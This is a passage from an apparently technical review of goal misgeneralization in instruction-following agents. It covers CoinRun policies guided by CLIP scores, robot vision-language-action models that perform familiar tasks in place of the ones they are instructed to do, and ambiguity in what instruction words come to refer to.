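Both kinds of guided policy outperformed InstructRL in all five tests. InstructRL failed, as the bound would suggest, because a sentence that never changes can't lower the cloning loss. Kim and colleagues did not run a cloned policy without text in the games, so their results can't show whether the sentence had a small effect or none. The nearest comparison is with the agents of Langosco and colleagues, which had no text, but those agents learned from reward rather than from recordings.

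The recordings may have made the problem worse. They came from agents trained on levels with the coin at the far right, and such an agent would probably run past a moved coin too. If so, the cloned policies were copying a demonstrator that was pursuing the correlate. A person trying to get the coin might have shown that intention in the recordings, for instance by heading for the coin rather than the wall behind it.

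### A score in place of the sentence

The guided policies never received the text as an input. Kim and colleagues instead used CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers in such a way that an image and a fitting caption end up with similar lists. For the image o at time t and the instruction x, the score is

r(o_t, x) = cos(f(o_t), g(x))

where f and g are CLIP's encoders for images and text, and the cosine is high when the two lists point in similar directions. For each moment of a recording, the researchers added up the scores from there to the end. They then trained the policy to predict the expert's action from the recent images and this total. In a new level, the policy starts with a high target (the 90th percentile of the totals in the recordings), and the program updates the target with the score of each new image. The policy thus receives a running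 figure for how much matching with "collect the coin" still lies ahead.

In the slides for their paper, Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage to the score changing with every image, whereas the text is fixed throughout an episode and gives the same signal throughout a task. They found that the score tended to rise as the agent neared the coin, both in the training levels and in levels with the coin elsewhere. CLIP had learned to connect the word with what a coin looks like from other images, where coins are not always on the right.

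Yet with a constant sentence, an image's score depends only on the image, so it adds no information. It does make the coin easier to use. A policy that learns from pixels has to learn to pick out the coin itself, and it has no need to while running right works. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) studied when a reward-trained CoinRun agent should ask for help, and found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. Such an agent has no representation of the coin to connect with the word "coin", but the score gives it a ready-made measure of closeness to the coin.

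A policy can also ignore the score, even when it would be useful. Kim and colleagues trained their policies to predict the next total as an extra task. Without this task, the policies reached only about 56% on the moved coin, whether or not the score was improved. With it, they reached 63% using the original score and 72% using the improved one. Hermann and colleagues' agent likewise learned to use words only with added prediction tasks.

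The improved score came from training small additional layers on the recordings while leaving CLIP unchanged. One training objective made the score rise smoothly towards the end of a run, and the other made the encoded images more useful for predicting the expert's actions. The recordings were risky training data because every CoinRun recording ended at the right-hand wall, so training could have made the score favour walls. The better results on moved coins suggest that this largely did not happen.

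When Kim and colleagues computed the score from an irrelevant sentence about a conference venue, performance fell significantly. It fell on the training levels too, so a bad score seems to disrupt play in general, and losing the goal can't explain the whole drop. They also gave some policies a picture of the goal from the test level. Using the picture as a fixed input led to worse results than the text-based score in all three games, but a score based on similarity to the picture did about as well as the text-based one. The benefit seems to come from receiving a measure of progress at each step, whether the goal is given in words or in pixels.

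Much of the failure remained, especially in the mazes. On the training levels, the policies with the fine-tuned score reached 90% of the expert's success in CoinRun, 75% in Maze I and 64% in Maze II. Even from that lower starting point in the mazes, moving the cheese cut their success by about half. Varying the training levels can do more, without any language. When Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each CoinRun level during training, the agent learned to cope with coins anywhere. Mazes were harder here too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top-right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

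Kim and colleagues compared their policies with one that used no text in only one experiment, which used a simulated robot arm. They trained the arm to lift a red cup using 100 demonstrations with the cup in one part of the table, then tested it with the cup in the remaining part. The policy without text succeeded in 20% of trials and the one with the fine-tuned score in 51%, while the original CLIP score brought no clear improvement. The result is weak evidence about goal misgeneralization because the scene had no rival goal, such as reaching the end of a level, and the arm may have failed because it could not lift the cup from the new positions.

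All of these policies learned by imitation, so they used the score to choose among ways of acting that the expert had shown and never searched for ways to raise it. Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of score as the reward. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) did this in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* and found that larger models gave more accurate rewards and produced more capable agents. On the original CoinRun levels such a reward would leave the ambiguity in place, but designers could keep training with it on levels where the coin has moved. Any error in the score, however, becomes an error in the reward. In *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) found that a little noise in such rewards could severely harm performance. They suspect the cause is rewards given for runs that did not fulfil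 the instruction. In hard tasks where the environment gave few rewards, their agents did worse with unfiltered scores than agents that relied on exploration alone.

### Getting the coin by accident

A policy can get a moved coin without pursuing it, and the more often this happens, the weaker the evidence a score of 72% gives that the policy is mostly pursuing the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often it happens with a baseline that learns nothing. The baseline switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right, and it got the moved coin in 55.5% of levels.

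Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent by reward in the usual way, with the coin at the right end of the level. In 50,000 test levels where the coin had been moved, the agent got it 59.1% of the time, but it didn't seem to be pursuing the coin. They saw it move on past the coin, and in one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. They think its 3.6-point lead over the baseline could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

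Armstrong and colleagues' own method, ACE, collects images from the new levels without any reward and forms two guesses about what the original reward was for. A person picks the right guess, and the agent trains on it. This agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59% for the usual agent. Perfect play would beat the baseline by only 44.5 points, and the usual agent gained 8% of that margin while ACE gained 36%. The researchers also saw the ACE agent turn back for a coin it had passed, which is better evidence of its goal than either percentage.

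Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even their agent trained only with coins at the right end missed visible coins less often than this baseline implied. Visible coins may therefore have attracted it slightly, an effect that can't be detected from the success rate alone.

Kim and colleagues' results need a similar correction, though it can't be exact because their levels were different and their scores are relative to an expert's. Policies that didn't use the image-text score got 56% on moved coins, which is close to what running right achieves by accident. InstructRL's 64% on the blue gem is also less impressive than it looks. Neither the object nor the sentence appeared in its training, yet it did at least as well as on the coin, where it scored below the 63% of the policies with the original CLIP score. A policy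 that relied on the word "coin" would probably do worse with a new word, while a policy that runs to the end of the level would do about equally well with either.

In the maze with three objects, a policy that always reached exactly one object, picked at random, would succeed about a third of the time, close to the guided policies' 33% and 38%. The guided policies may still have chosen better than chance, because they failed to reach the line in many training mazes and so presumably reached no object in many test mazes. Kim and colleagues report how often a policy reached the right object (the instructed-task rate) but not how often it reached a wrong one (the correlate rate).

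Abdel Sadek and colleagues did measure both in their experiments without language. Besides the true reward, they scored each agent on the correlate, which was not used in training. In the game of keys and chests, they counted the keys each agent carried. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys had collected more than it could use. Agents with low reward scored high on the correlate, which shows that they had kept their abilities but were using them for the wrong goal.

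## Robot policies that do the familiar task instead of the instructed one

Kim and colleagues gave their CoinRun policies the same sentence throughout training. Robot policies receive many different sentences and start from models that already connect words with images, so they have a better chance of learning to use an instruction. Yet when a scene suggests a familiar task and the instruction names another, most of the robot policies tested do the familiar one.

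### How a VLA learns, and why its scenes come with few tasks

Developers build a VLA by taking a pretrained vision-language model, adding a part that outputs movements, and training the combined model on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, predicts the next few arm movements directly. π0 and π0.5, with about 3 billion parameters each, start from random numbers and refine them step by step into a short sequence of movements. Developers then fine-tune the policy for particular tasks by behaviour cloning on a smaller set of demonstrations.

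The instruction takes up only a few dozen of the tokens (units of input) that such a model processes, while the camera images take up hundreds or thousands. Fang and colleagues think this imbalance may weaken the instruction's influence, but they also blame the demonstrations. A table with several objects allows many tasks, but a person has to steer the arm through every demonstration, so a dataset often covers only a few tasks per scene. The fine-tuned policy then associates each scene with those few tasks.

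Pooling many datasets does not necessarily make a policy follow instructions. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces shortcuts in large robot datasets to low diversity within each component dataset and large differences between them. For example, if one laboratory recorded only cup stacking and another only drawer opening, a policy could tell which task to do from the look of the room, without using the instruction. *π0.7* (2026), which describes a later model in the π series, reports that a policy often ignores language in scenes where the robot always did the same thing in the training data.

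LIBERO has the same weakness, but its standard test does not reveal it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted very slightly. So a policy can score above 90% by repeating what it did in training.

### Conflict tests in familiar scenes

LIBERO-CF, which Fang and colleagues built on LIBERO's scenes, has 50 tasks in four suites. In CF-Spatial (15 tasks), the instructions name objects that were only part of the background in training. In CF-Object (10 tasks), they name a different object from the usual one, and in CF-Long (10 tasks), they do so within tasks of several steps. CF-OOD (15 tasks) adds objects that never appeared in fine-tuning. Each policy attempted every task 50 times. The table shows how often it touched the relevant object and how often it completed the task, averaged over the suites.

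| Policy | Touched instructed object | Completed instructed task | Touched familiar object | Completed familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT hardly ever completed the instructed task, and π0.5 completed the familiar task more than four times as often as the instructed one. In CF-Long, however, X-VLA completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials and the familiar one in 9.1%, although it never completed the instructed task in CF-Object. π0 also completed the instructed task more often than the familiar one in CF-Spatial, by 34.4% to 19.1%.

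The instruction often had some effect even when the policy failed to follow it. Fang and colleagues plotted where π0.5 closed its gripper in 50 trials of pick-and-place tasks. The grasps clustered tightly around the familiar object when the policy was given the familiar instruction, but spread over both that object and the instructed one when it was given a conflicting instruction.

The rates also depend on which copy of a policy researchers test. In CF-Object, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 5.8% of trials and the familiar one in 66.8%. Xie and Alanwar used a different fine-tuned copy and their own set of swapped instructions, and found the two rates almost equal. A single score is therefore weak evidence about π0.5 in general, though both copies mostly failed to complete the instructed task.

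### When the instruction is missing or meaningless

Fang and colleagues also ran the policies on the standard LIBERO tasks with no instruction. Average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, so the images alone were often enough for both to complete the task. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, both succeeded about 10% of the time.

π0 fell much further, from 94.2% to 18.5%. That might suggest that it relies more on its instructions, yet it completed the familiar task in 45.0% of the conflict tests. It seems to need some instruction in order to act well, but often does not do what the instruction asks.

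When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with nonsense strings such as "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements and still went for the salad dressing. Its behavior also changed little when they kept the original instruction and changed the scene. With a can of alphabet soup in place of the salad dressing, the robot picked up the soup, and with nothing there, it closed its gripper on air. These are individual demonstrations without success rates, in a scene whose layout is enough to identify the task.

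Xie and Alanwar tested how nonsense instructions affect robot policies in different scenes. In the LIBERO-Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials when random letters replaced the instruction, and π0.5 succeeded in 62% to 72% with unreadable or empty instructions. In LIBERO-Goal, both policies succeeded in only about 10% of trials under the same conditions, and they performed a default task, such as turning on the stove, whichever task the tester wanted. The conclusion that VLAs ignore corrupted instructions therefore holds only for some scenes.

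A missing or garbled instruction is also unlike anything in training, and that alone may make a policy do worse. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) found that π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to empty instructions but little to instructions that named objects absent from the scene.

Training a policy without language from the start avoids this problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy this way, with 48.9 million parameters, in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*. Without language, its success in LIBERO-Goal fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about the same as picking one of the ten tasks at random. In the other three LIBERO suites, it lost at most 11.2 percentage points. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, removing language raised success slightly, from 75.8% to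 78.5% in plain scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in visually varied ones.

Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess the task from the policy's internal state at the start of each trial. Without language, the classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time on RoboTwin but only 8.6% of the time on LIBERO-Goal. So the policy needed language only where the first image didn't reveal the task, which agrees with what Lian and colleagues found when they trained on LIBERO without instructions. The small policy has no pretrained vision-language model and attempted only tasks from its training, so the result doesn't show how useful language is for new tasks.

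Even policies trained with instructions can perform worse on RoboTwin when given a bad one. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four such policies with randomly generated sentences. In the plain scenes, π0.5 fell from 72.8% to 48.9%, and LingBot-VA, a policy that also learns to predict future video frames, fell from 92.9% to 59.6%. If the RoboTwin scenes already identify the task, the policies probably did worse more because the odd input disrupted them than because they lacked information. These results are therefore poor evidence that the policies would have followed a different, sensible instruction.

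An unrelated instruction does not always disrupt a policy. *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) tested GR00T N1.7 in a fixed scene where a humanoid robot has to pick up a tool and break blocks of ice. The policy succeeded in 77% of trials with the proper instruction and in 84% when the instruction was "The weather is nice today".

### Two cues that would each be enough

These results fit the information bound, since the instruction has the most influence where the task is hardest to infer from the scene. But the LIBERO suites also differ in their objects and movements, and researchers usually fine-tune a separate copy of OpenVLA-OFT for each suite. Xie and Alanwar removed the difference in training by testing a single copy trained on all four suites. With swapped instructions, it completed the instructed task in 98% of trials in LIBERO-Goal and in none in LIBERO-Object, so the same network can use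 its instruction in one scene and ignore it in another. But the LIBERO-Goal scene has no single familiar task to compete with the instruction, so the 98% is not evidence that an instruction can overcome a habit.

Xie and Alanwar tested whether predictability is the cause by fine-tuning OpenVLA twice on the 428 demonstrations of LIBERO-Goal. In one run, they painted a small coloured square in the corner of every image from the main camera, using ten colours that each stood for a task. This tag made the instruction redundant, as the layout does in LIBERO-Object. The other run had no tag. If redundancy were enough to make a policy ignore its instruction, the tagged policy should have relied on the colour instead.

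The tagged policy learned almost nothing from the tag, even though the tag identified the task in every frame. When the tag indicated one task and the instruction another, the tagged policy completed the instructed task in 92% of trials, compared with 93% for the untagged policy. When the instruction was unreadable, the tagged policy completed the tag's task in only 7% to 8% of trials, while the untagged policy completed the same tasks in 3% to 6%.

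Xie and Alanwar think the policy relied on the instruction rather than the square because OpenVLA's pretraining had already connected words with actions. The policy could therefore fit the demonstrations by using the instruction, which left little error from which to learn about the square. They think the policy relies on the layout in LIBERO-Object because the vision part of the network already represents it. When either of two cues would be enough, training may favour whichever one the model can use sooner.

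This result is also evidence against the claim by Lian and colleagues that a model cannot learn to depend on an instruction that the scene makes redundant. The instruction added no information in training, yet it kept nearly all of its influence. However, this was a single experiment that used a small coloured square as the tag and a fairly short fine-tuning run that adjusted only a limited set of added weights. A more conspicuous tag or longer training might have produced a different result. An arrangement of objects is also harder to ignore than a coloured square, because the robot has to look at the objects to pick them up.

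### Wrong goal or missing skill

Many of the instructed tasks in LIBERO-CF were rare or absent in fine-tuning, so the policies might have failed because they could not do those tasks. Completing the familiar task shows that a policy still works in general, but it may be unable to pick up the object that the instruction names.

Fang and colleagues removed the familiar object from the CF-Spatial scenes and left the instructions unchanged. Average success on the instructed tasks doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. For π0.5, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policies received no further training, so they must already have been able to do the tasks in many of the trials they had failed.

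The policies still failed 60% of the time, probably in part because they lacked skill. With the familiar object gone, π0 touched the right object in 92.7% of trials but completed the task in only 51.1%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%, and it touched the right object in less than a third of trials. It may have lacked the skill, or it may have repeated the familiar movement even without the object, as the robot in Zhou and colleagues' tests did when it grasped at the place where the salad dressing used to be. Removing an object can also make the remaining ones easier to reach or recognise, so the removal of a rival goal may not account for all of the improvement.

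Fang and colleagues' trials with a real robot arm separate the two explanations better, because some of the instructed tasks needed hardly any new skill. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one each for the left and right cups. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when told to pick up the left one, and in 7 of 10 when told to pick up the right one. It grasped the middle cup successfully in all 15 of those trials.

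In another task, the robot had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the robot still put both on the tray in 8 of 10 trials. The instructed task was clearly within its ability, since it only had to move the apple and then stop.

Imbalanced demonstrations do not always have this effect. In a test with soft drink cans, π0.5 was again trained on an imbalanced set, with 20 demonstrations for Coke and one each for Sprite and Fanta. But when instructed to get Sprite or Fanta, it went for the correct can in 19 of 20 trials. Perhaps its pretraining had prepared it better for the names and looks of soft drinks than for "left" and "right".

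Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 with either no demonstrations or two demonstrations of each neglected task. With two demonstrations, the policy put a cup in a basket in 8 of 10 trials, up from 0 with none, and on a plate in 8 of 10, up from 3. It succeeded in only 4 of 10 trials for the left cup and 2 of 10 for the right, up from 0 for both. Shah and colleagues' definition of capability allows for a little tuning, and the policy comes close to meeting it on the basket and plate tasks. However, the added demonstrations also taught the policy that the same scene can involve more than one task, so they may have changed its goal as well as its skill.

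*InstructMove* (2026) is a benchmark with similar-looking objects, where only the instruction identifies the target. When π0.5 fails on it, it mostly does a different task from the instructed one. In one set of tasks, it failed to reach the instructed object in 18 trials, and in most of those it lifted a different object.

### Newer policies

The same failure appears in robot policies from 2026. Jiang and colleagues used ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six objects each and changed only which object the instruction named. The robot could see and reach every alternative, and each one had appeared in the training data. The table shows the results from these scenes and from six real ones. FastWAM, like LingBot-VA, learns to predict video as well as movements.

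| Policy | Setting | Completed instructed task | Completed familiar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 3.3% | 90.8% |

Learning to predict video evidently did not make the policies follow instructions. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a larger group of policies trained on RoboTwin, where policies never need the instruction to choose an object in the tasks with coloured blocks. They placed several candidate objects in a new scene and restarted it from the same state under a series of instructions, each naming a different candidate. A policy passed only if it moved the named object first every time. A policy that always chose the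 same object would therefore fail, even though it would appear to succeed whenever the instruction named that object.

Ten policies passed in 3.9% of 1,000 starting states. Picking an object at random each time would pass in 16%. The policies did worse than chance because, in 68% of the states, they moved the same object first whatever the instruction. An agent built on the language model GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, passed in 44 of 50 states, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

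Ordinary success rates were misleading about these preferences. Across the policies, the success rate was 77.0% in a scene where the instructed target was the smaller block and 1.2% in one where it was the block on the plate. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the policies' preference for the smaller block and their tendency not to choose the one on the plate.

They also checked whether unfamiliar scenes or missing skills could explain the results. In unchanged training scenes, five of six policies never moved the blue block first in 100 runs when told to pick it up, while the sixth, π0.5, did so in 15 of 20. Nine of the ten policies could reliably do at least nine of the ten training tasks whose skills the new scenes required. When a separate vision-language agent chose the object and a policy called DM0.5 only carried out the movement, the pair succeeded from 16 of 30 starting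 states in three scenes, while DM0.5 alone had succeeded from none.

In three training tasks, the policies preferred the object that was handled first in the demonstrations. Li and colleagues had predicted this for one of the tasks before they collected the data. They did not retrain any policy with the order changed, so they cannot be sure that the order caused the preference. The demonstrations also can't be the whole explanation. LingBot-VA and π0.5 had reportedly trained on the same demonstrations as the other policies, but in a scene with blocks of three colours, LingBot-VA passed from all ten starting states and π0.5 from six. As with the coloured tag, differences between policies before fine-tuning may affect which cue they use.

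*π0.7* reports more progress. In one task, "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", the model was told to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the usual direction in its training data. The paper found that π0.7 followed instructions considerably better than π0.5 and a model between the two, and well enough to overcome the data's bias in the tasks tested. The developers were evaluating their own model on selected tasks, but the results are evidence that a VLA need not always do the familiar task.

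A robot that picks up the wrong object may have ignored the instruction or matched its words to the wrong thing, and Li and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish the two. Jiang and colleagues investigated this by examining the internal representations of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. A simple classifier could identify the instructed object almost perfectly from the networks' representations of the instruction. Because the instruction names the object, this shows only that the networks do not lose that information. But fine-tuning did change how π0.5 organised these representations. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object had similar representations, whereas afterwards the middle layers grouped them mainly by scene. In one example, the instruction named the BBQ sauce, but the network's attention from those words stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked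 up.

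## What the words of an instruction come to refer to

A policy can respond to every change in its instruction and still pursue something that only correlates with the stated goal, like the agent that treats "coin" as "right" and "gem" as "left". A conflict test that changes the instruction in a fixed scene can miss this fault, because the policy goes to a different place for each instruction and finds the right object there. To expose the fault, a tester has to move the object while keeping the instruction the same.

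### A key that is always red

Suppose an agent is trained by reward in rooms that each contain a red key and a blue ball in random positions. The instruction is "key" or "ball", equally often, and touching the right object earns a reward of 1. An agent that ignored the instruction would lose half the reward, so training strongly favours using it. But training doesn't determine whether the two words refer to shapes or to colours. The table compares the two readings in a training room and in a test room where the colours are swapped.

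| Room | Instruction | Words refer to shapes | Words refer to colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: red key, blue ball | "key" | red key, reward 1 | red key, reward 1 |
| Training: red key, blue ball | "ball" | blue ball, reward 1 | blue ball, reward 1 |
| Test: blue key, red ball | "key" | blue key, reward 1 | red ball, reward 0 |
| Test: blue key, red ball | "ball" | red ball, reward 1 | blue key, reward 0 |

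An agent that has linked the instruction's words to colours scores perfectly in training and zero in the test, even though it is just as capable in the test and uses the instruction every time.

Teaching the agent more words may not settle what each one refers to, just as adding "get the gem" did not settle the meaning of "get the coin". An agent that learns "red" from red cups and hats can still treat "key" as a synonym for "red". If it learns "cup" and "hat" from objects of many colours, it might take "key" to name a kind of object too, but this depends on how the network generalizes from its other words.

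### How other words affect a new one

In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) measured this effect with a test psychologists had devised for young children. Like the agent of Hermann and colleagues, theirs learned one-word instructions by reward in rooms with two objects. One was a nonsense word such as "dax", which always named an object of one shape and colour, such as a black pencil. No other object in training was black or a pencil. In the test, the agent was told "dax" and had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork.

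Whether the agent chose by colour or by shape depended on which other words it had learned. An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words strongly preferred the object of the same colour, and one that had learned eight of each also preferred colour. Only an agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred shape.

Hill and colleagues think the agent favoured colour in the balanced case because its input gives the colour of each pixel directly, while the network has to work out shapes. They suggest that children favour shape partly because they hear so many words for shapes. The experiment doesn't show what proportion of shape words would reverse the agent's preference, because no agent learned many shape words along with a few colour words. The researchers reported only the best 5 of 16 training runs, which may hide some variation. Ramanauskas and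 Şimşek, who trained far more agents and used no words, found no consistent preference between colour and shape.

A designer who wants "key" to refer to a shape could therefore include many other shape words in training. That would make the intended reading more likely, but it would provide no evidence about "key" itself. Adding a few blue keys to the training examples would provide that evidence.

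### Instructions that call up a place

In robot demonstrations, the correlate of a word is often a place or a movement. If the butter stands in the same spot in every demonstration of "pick up the butter", the policy can learn to go to that spot. The bound on what an instruction can be worth has a counterpart for the scene:

I(a; s | l) = H(a | l) − H(a | s, l)

The conditional mutual information I(a; s | l) measures how much the scene s reduces uncertainty about the action a once the instruction l is known. If each instruction always comes with nearly the same movement, the uncertainty left after the instruction, H(a | l), is close to zero, and the policy gains little by checking where the object is. To learn that a word refers to an object rather than a place, the policy needs scenes in which the same instruction calls for different actions. Such scenes don't settle every ambiguity. For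 example, if a red key appears in a different position each time but its colour and shape always occur together, the policy can't tell which of the two the instruction refers to.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe the faulty policy as a lookup that finds the training instruction most similar to the current one and performs the movement paired with it. They ran 381 trials of a fine-tuned π0.5 with changed instructions or scenes and compared its movements with those in the demonstrations. It repeated the original task in 52% of the trials and did a different task from its training in 15%. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and its movement became incoherent in only 4%. The researchers designed the trials to provoke such errors, so these shares are not failure rates for ordinary use.

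When Chen, Hou and colleagues swapped two objects and then also shifted them, the arm adjusted to the shift in all nine trials, but it followed the object now in the usual place instead of the one the instruction named. The policy was therefore not replaying fixed movements; it used the instruction to select a destination, which was wrong, and then used vision to guide the details of the movement.

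*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li et al., November 2026) traced this error inside the network. After the requested object was swapped with another, five of the six VLAs tested first closed the gripper at the object's training location in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved object in 42.

To test whether the scene or the instruction was sending the arm back to the old location, Zhang and colleagues left five scenes unchanged and asked for an object whose training location was elsewhere in the scene. OpenVLA-OFT and another VLA, TurboVLA, always went to the place that the scene's usual task required, and a third, SmolVLA, did so in 84% of trials, so these three largely ignored the instruction. π0, its variant π0-FAST and π0.5 went to the requested object's training location in 79% to 99% of trials, even though a different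 object stood there. For these policies, the instruction determined the destination, but that destination was a location remembered from training.

In LIBERO-Object, ignoring the instruction is easy to confuse with going to the place where the requested object sat in training, because every task puts its object in one of only two positions. If the requested object shares its training location with the scene's usual object, an arm that goes there picks up the usual object and seems to have ignored the instruction. This probably doesn't explain most of the failures that Jiang and colleagues found in the same suite. An arm going to remembered locations should sometimes have headed for a third object, but their copy of π0.5 headed for the usual object in 86.5% of trials and for the requested one in 13.0%, which leaves hardly any trials for a third.

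### Two routes from a word to a movement

In a VLA, a mechanism called attention passes information between the tokens for the images, the instruction and the planned movement. The word "butter" can affect the movement directly, when the movement tokens attend to the instruction, or indirectly, when the image tokens attend to the instruction and the movement tokens then attend to the image tokens. Only the indirect route passes through the part of the network that represents where the butter is now.

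Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in π0.5 by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the images or the instruction. Each row of the table shows the results of 200 trials with the requested object moved.

| Blocked route | Closed on requested object | Closed at its training location | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
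| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The robot could complete more tasks than the first column suggests because the count is cautious. In two of the five tasks, the moved object was in a location familiar from other tasks, so the researchers did not count closing on it as evidence that the policy had found it.

Blocking the route through the image eliminated the successful reaches, so π0.5 must already have been using the object's current position to some extent. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the successful reaches, so that route had been directing the arm to the old location. In the original scenes, where both routes lead to the same place, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Good performance in training therefore did not favor one route over the other.

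In a further test, the movement tokens received an instruction for a different object while the image tokens kept the proper one. When the proper instruction asked for orange juice, the swap sent the arm to the other object's training location in 16 of 50 trials, and it never went there otherwise. This is fairly direct evidence that the instruction carries a remembered place straight to the movement tokens. But the test does not fully separate this route from the one through the image, because the instruction tokens have already received information from the image and the image tokens may also carry remembered places. All of these trials used simulated LIBERO scenes.

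### When the sentence itself is ambiguous

A competent speaker of English would have understood all of these instructions, but other instructions would leave that speaker unsure too. If a red cuboid and a blue cuboid are on the table, "reach the cuboid" doesn't specify which one, however well the agent has learned the word. More varied training can't resolve this, because only the person who gave the instruction knows which cuboid they meant.

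*Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (Röder and Eppe, 2022) describes a simulated robot arm that may reach for the red cuboid when the instructor meant the blue one. When the instructor says "sorry, the blue cuboid", the program appends these words to the original instruction. The policy acts on both together, so the correction can be short. After "grasp the cube", for example, "actually, the green" is enough to rule out a green cuboid.

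Röder and Eppe trained a simulated robot arm by reward, with a correction in half of the episodes, and it learned to use corrections in reaching and pushing tasks. Corrections that named what the instructor didn't want, such as "not the red one", were slightly harder to learn than those that named the right object. With only two objects, the arm could succeed by switching to the other one whenever it received a correction, without understanding it. With three objects, the arm needed millions of simulation steps on the pushing task before it succeeded more often than it could have without using corrections. Röder and Eppe left out tasks that were too hard for their learning algorithm.

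Restating the goal can catch a mistake earlier than a correction, which comes after the agent has started on the wrong task. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, studied an artificial teacher and learner with a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block. Each goal is to bring two of the blocks together, and an instruction can mention only one feature of each block. "Put the blue block next to the red block" therefore fits two goals.

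The learner estimates the goal g from the instruction i with Bayes' rule:

P(g | i) ∝ P(i | g) × P(g)

A teacher that chooses at random among valid instructions has eight for joining the red and striped blocks and seven for joining the red and plain blue ones. The ambiguous instruction therefore has a probability of 1/8 under the first goal and 1/7 under the second. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, the learner should give the first goal a probability of 7/15, or 47%, and the second 53%. The learner picks a goal and describes it in a new instruction. The teacher infers the goal from that instruction and accepts or rejects it. The learner starts moving blocks only after the teacher accepts.

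Suppose the teacher meant the striped blue block, but the learner has picked the plain one. If the learner says "put the plain block next to the red block", the teacher can tell that something is wrong. If it says "put the red block next to the blue block", the restatement is as ambiguous as the original instruction, and the teacher may accept the wrong goal. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues tested a teacher that used only instructions that fit a single goal, and a learner that became less likely to reuse a description the teacher had rejected. Each change helped the learner master the tasks with fewer instructions, and the two together helped most. With both, misunderstandings eventually stopped, but they kept accumulating at a constant rate when the learner never adjusted its descriptions.

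A robot can also resolve an ambiguous instruction by asking questions. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), a robot asked about the features of similar objects until only one candidate remained, and it identified the right object in 88.5% of cases on a set of 120 scenes. But the robot first has to recognise that it needs to ask. *CLARA* (2026) reports that large vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless prompted to seek clarification.

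These exchanges help much less when training has linked a word to a correlate of what it means. An agent that connects "key" with red things could restate its goal as "get the key", and the user would approve. In π0.5, the route through the image could help the model say correctly where the butter is while the direct route still sends the arm elsewhere. A correction might fix the current attempt, but the agent will make the same mistake next time unless the designer also trains on the correction.

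### What pretraining supplies and what fine-tuning keeps

Pretraining can provide examples that the task data lack, but the benefit depends on the encoder's training data. *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020) found that agents with encoders pretrained on text followed instructions with unfamiliar synonyms much better. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) extended this to instructions in 16 new languages, but stresses that the technique only adds ways to trigger the same trained behaviours. A text encoder links words to other words, so if an agent has learned to associate "key" with red things, it will probably associate the French "clé" with them too.

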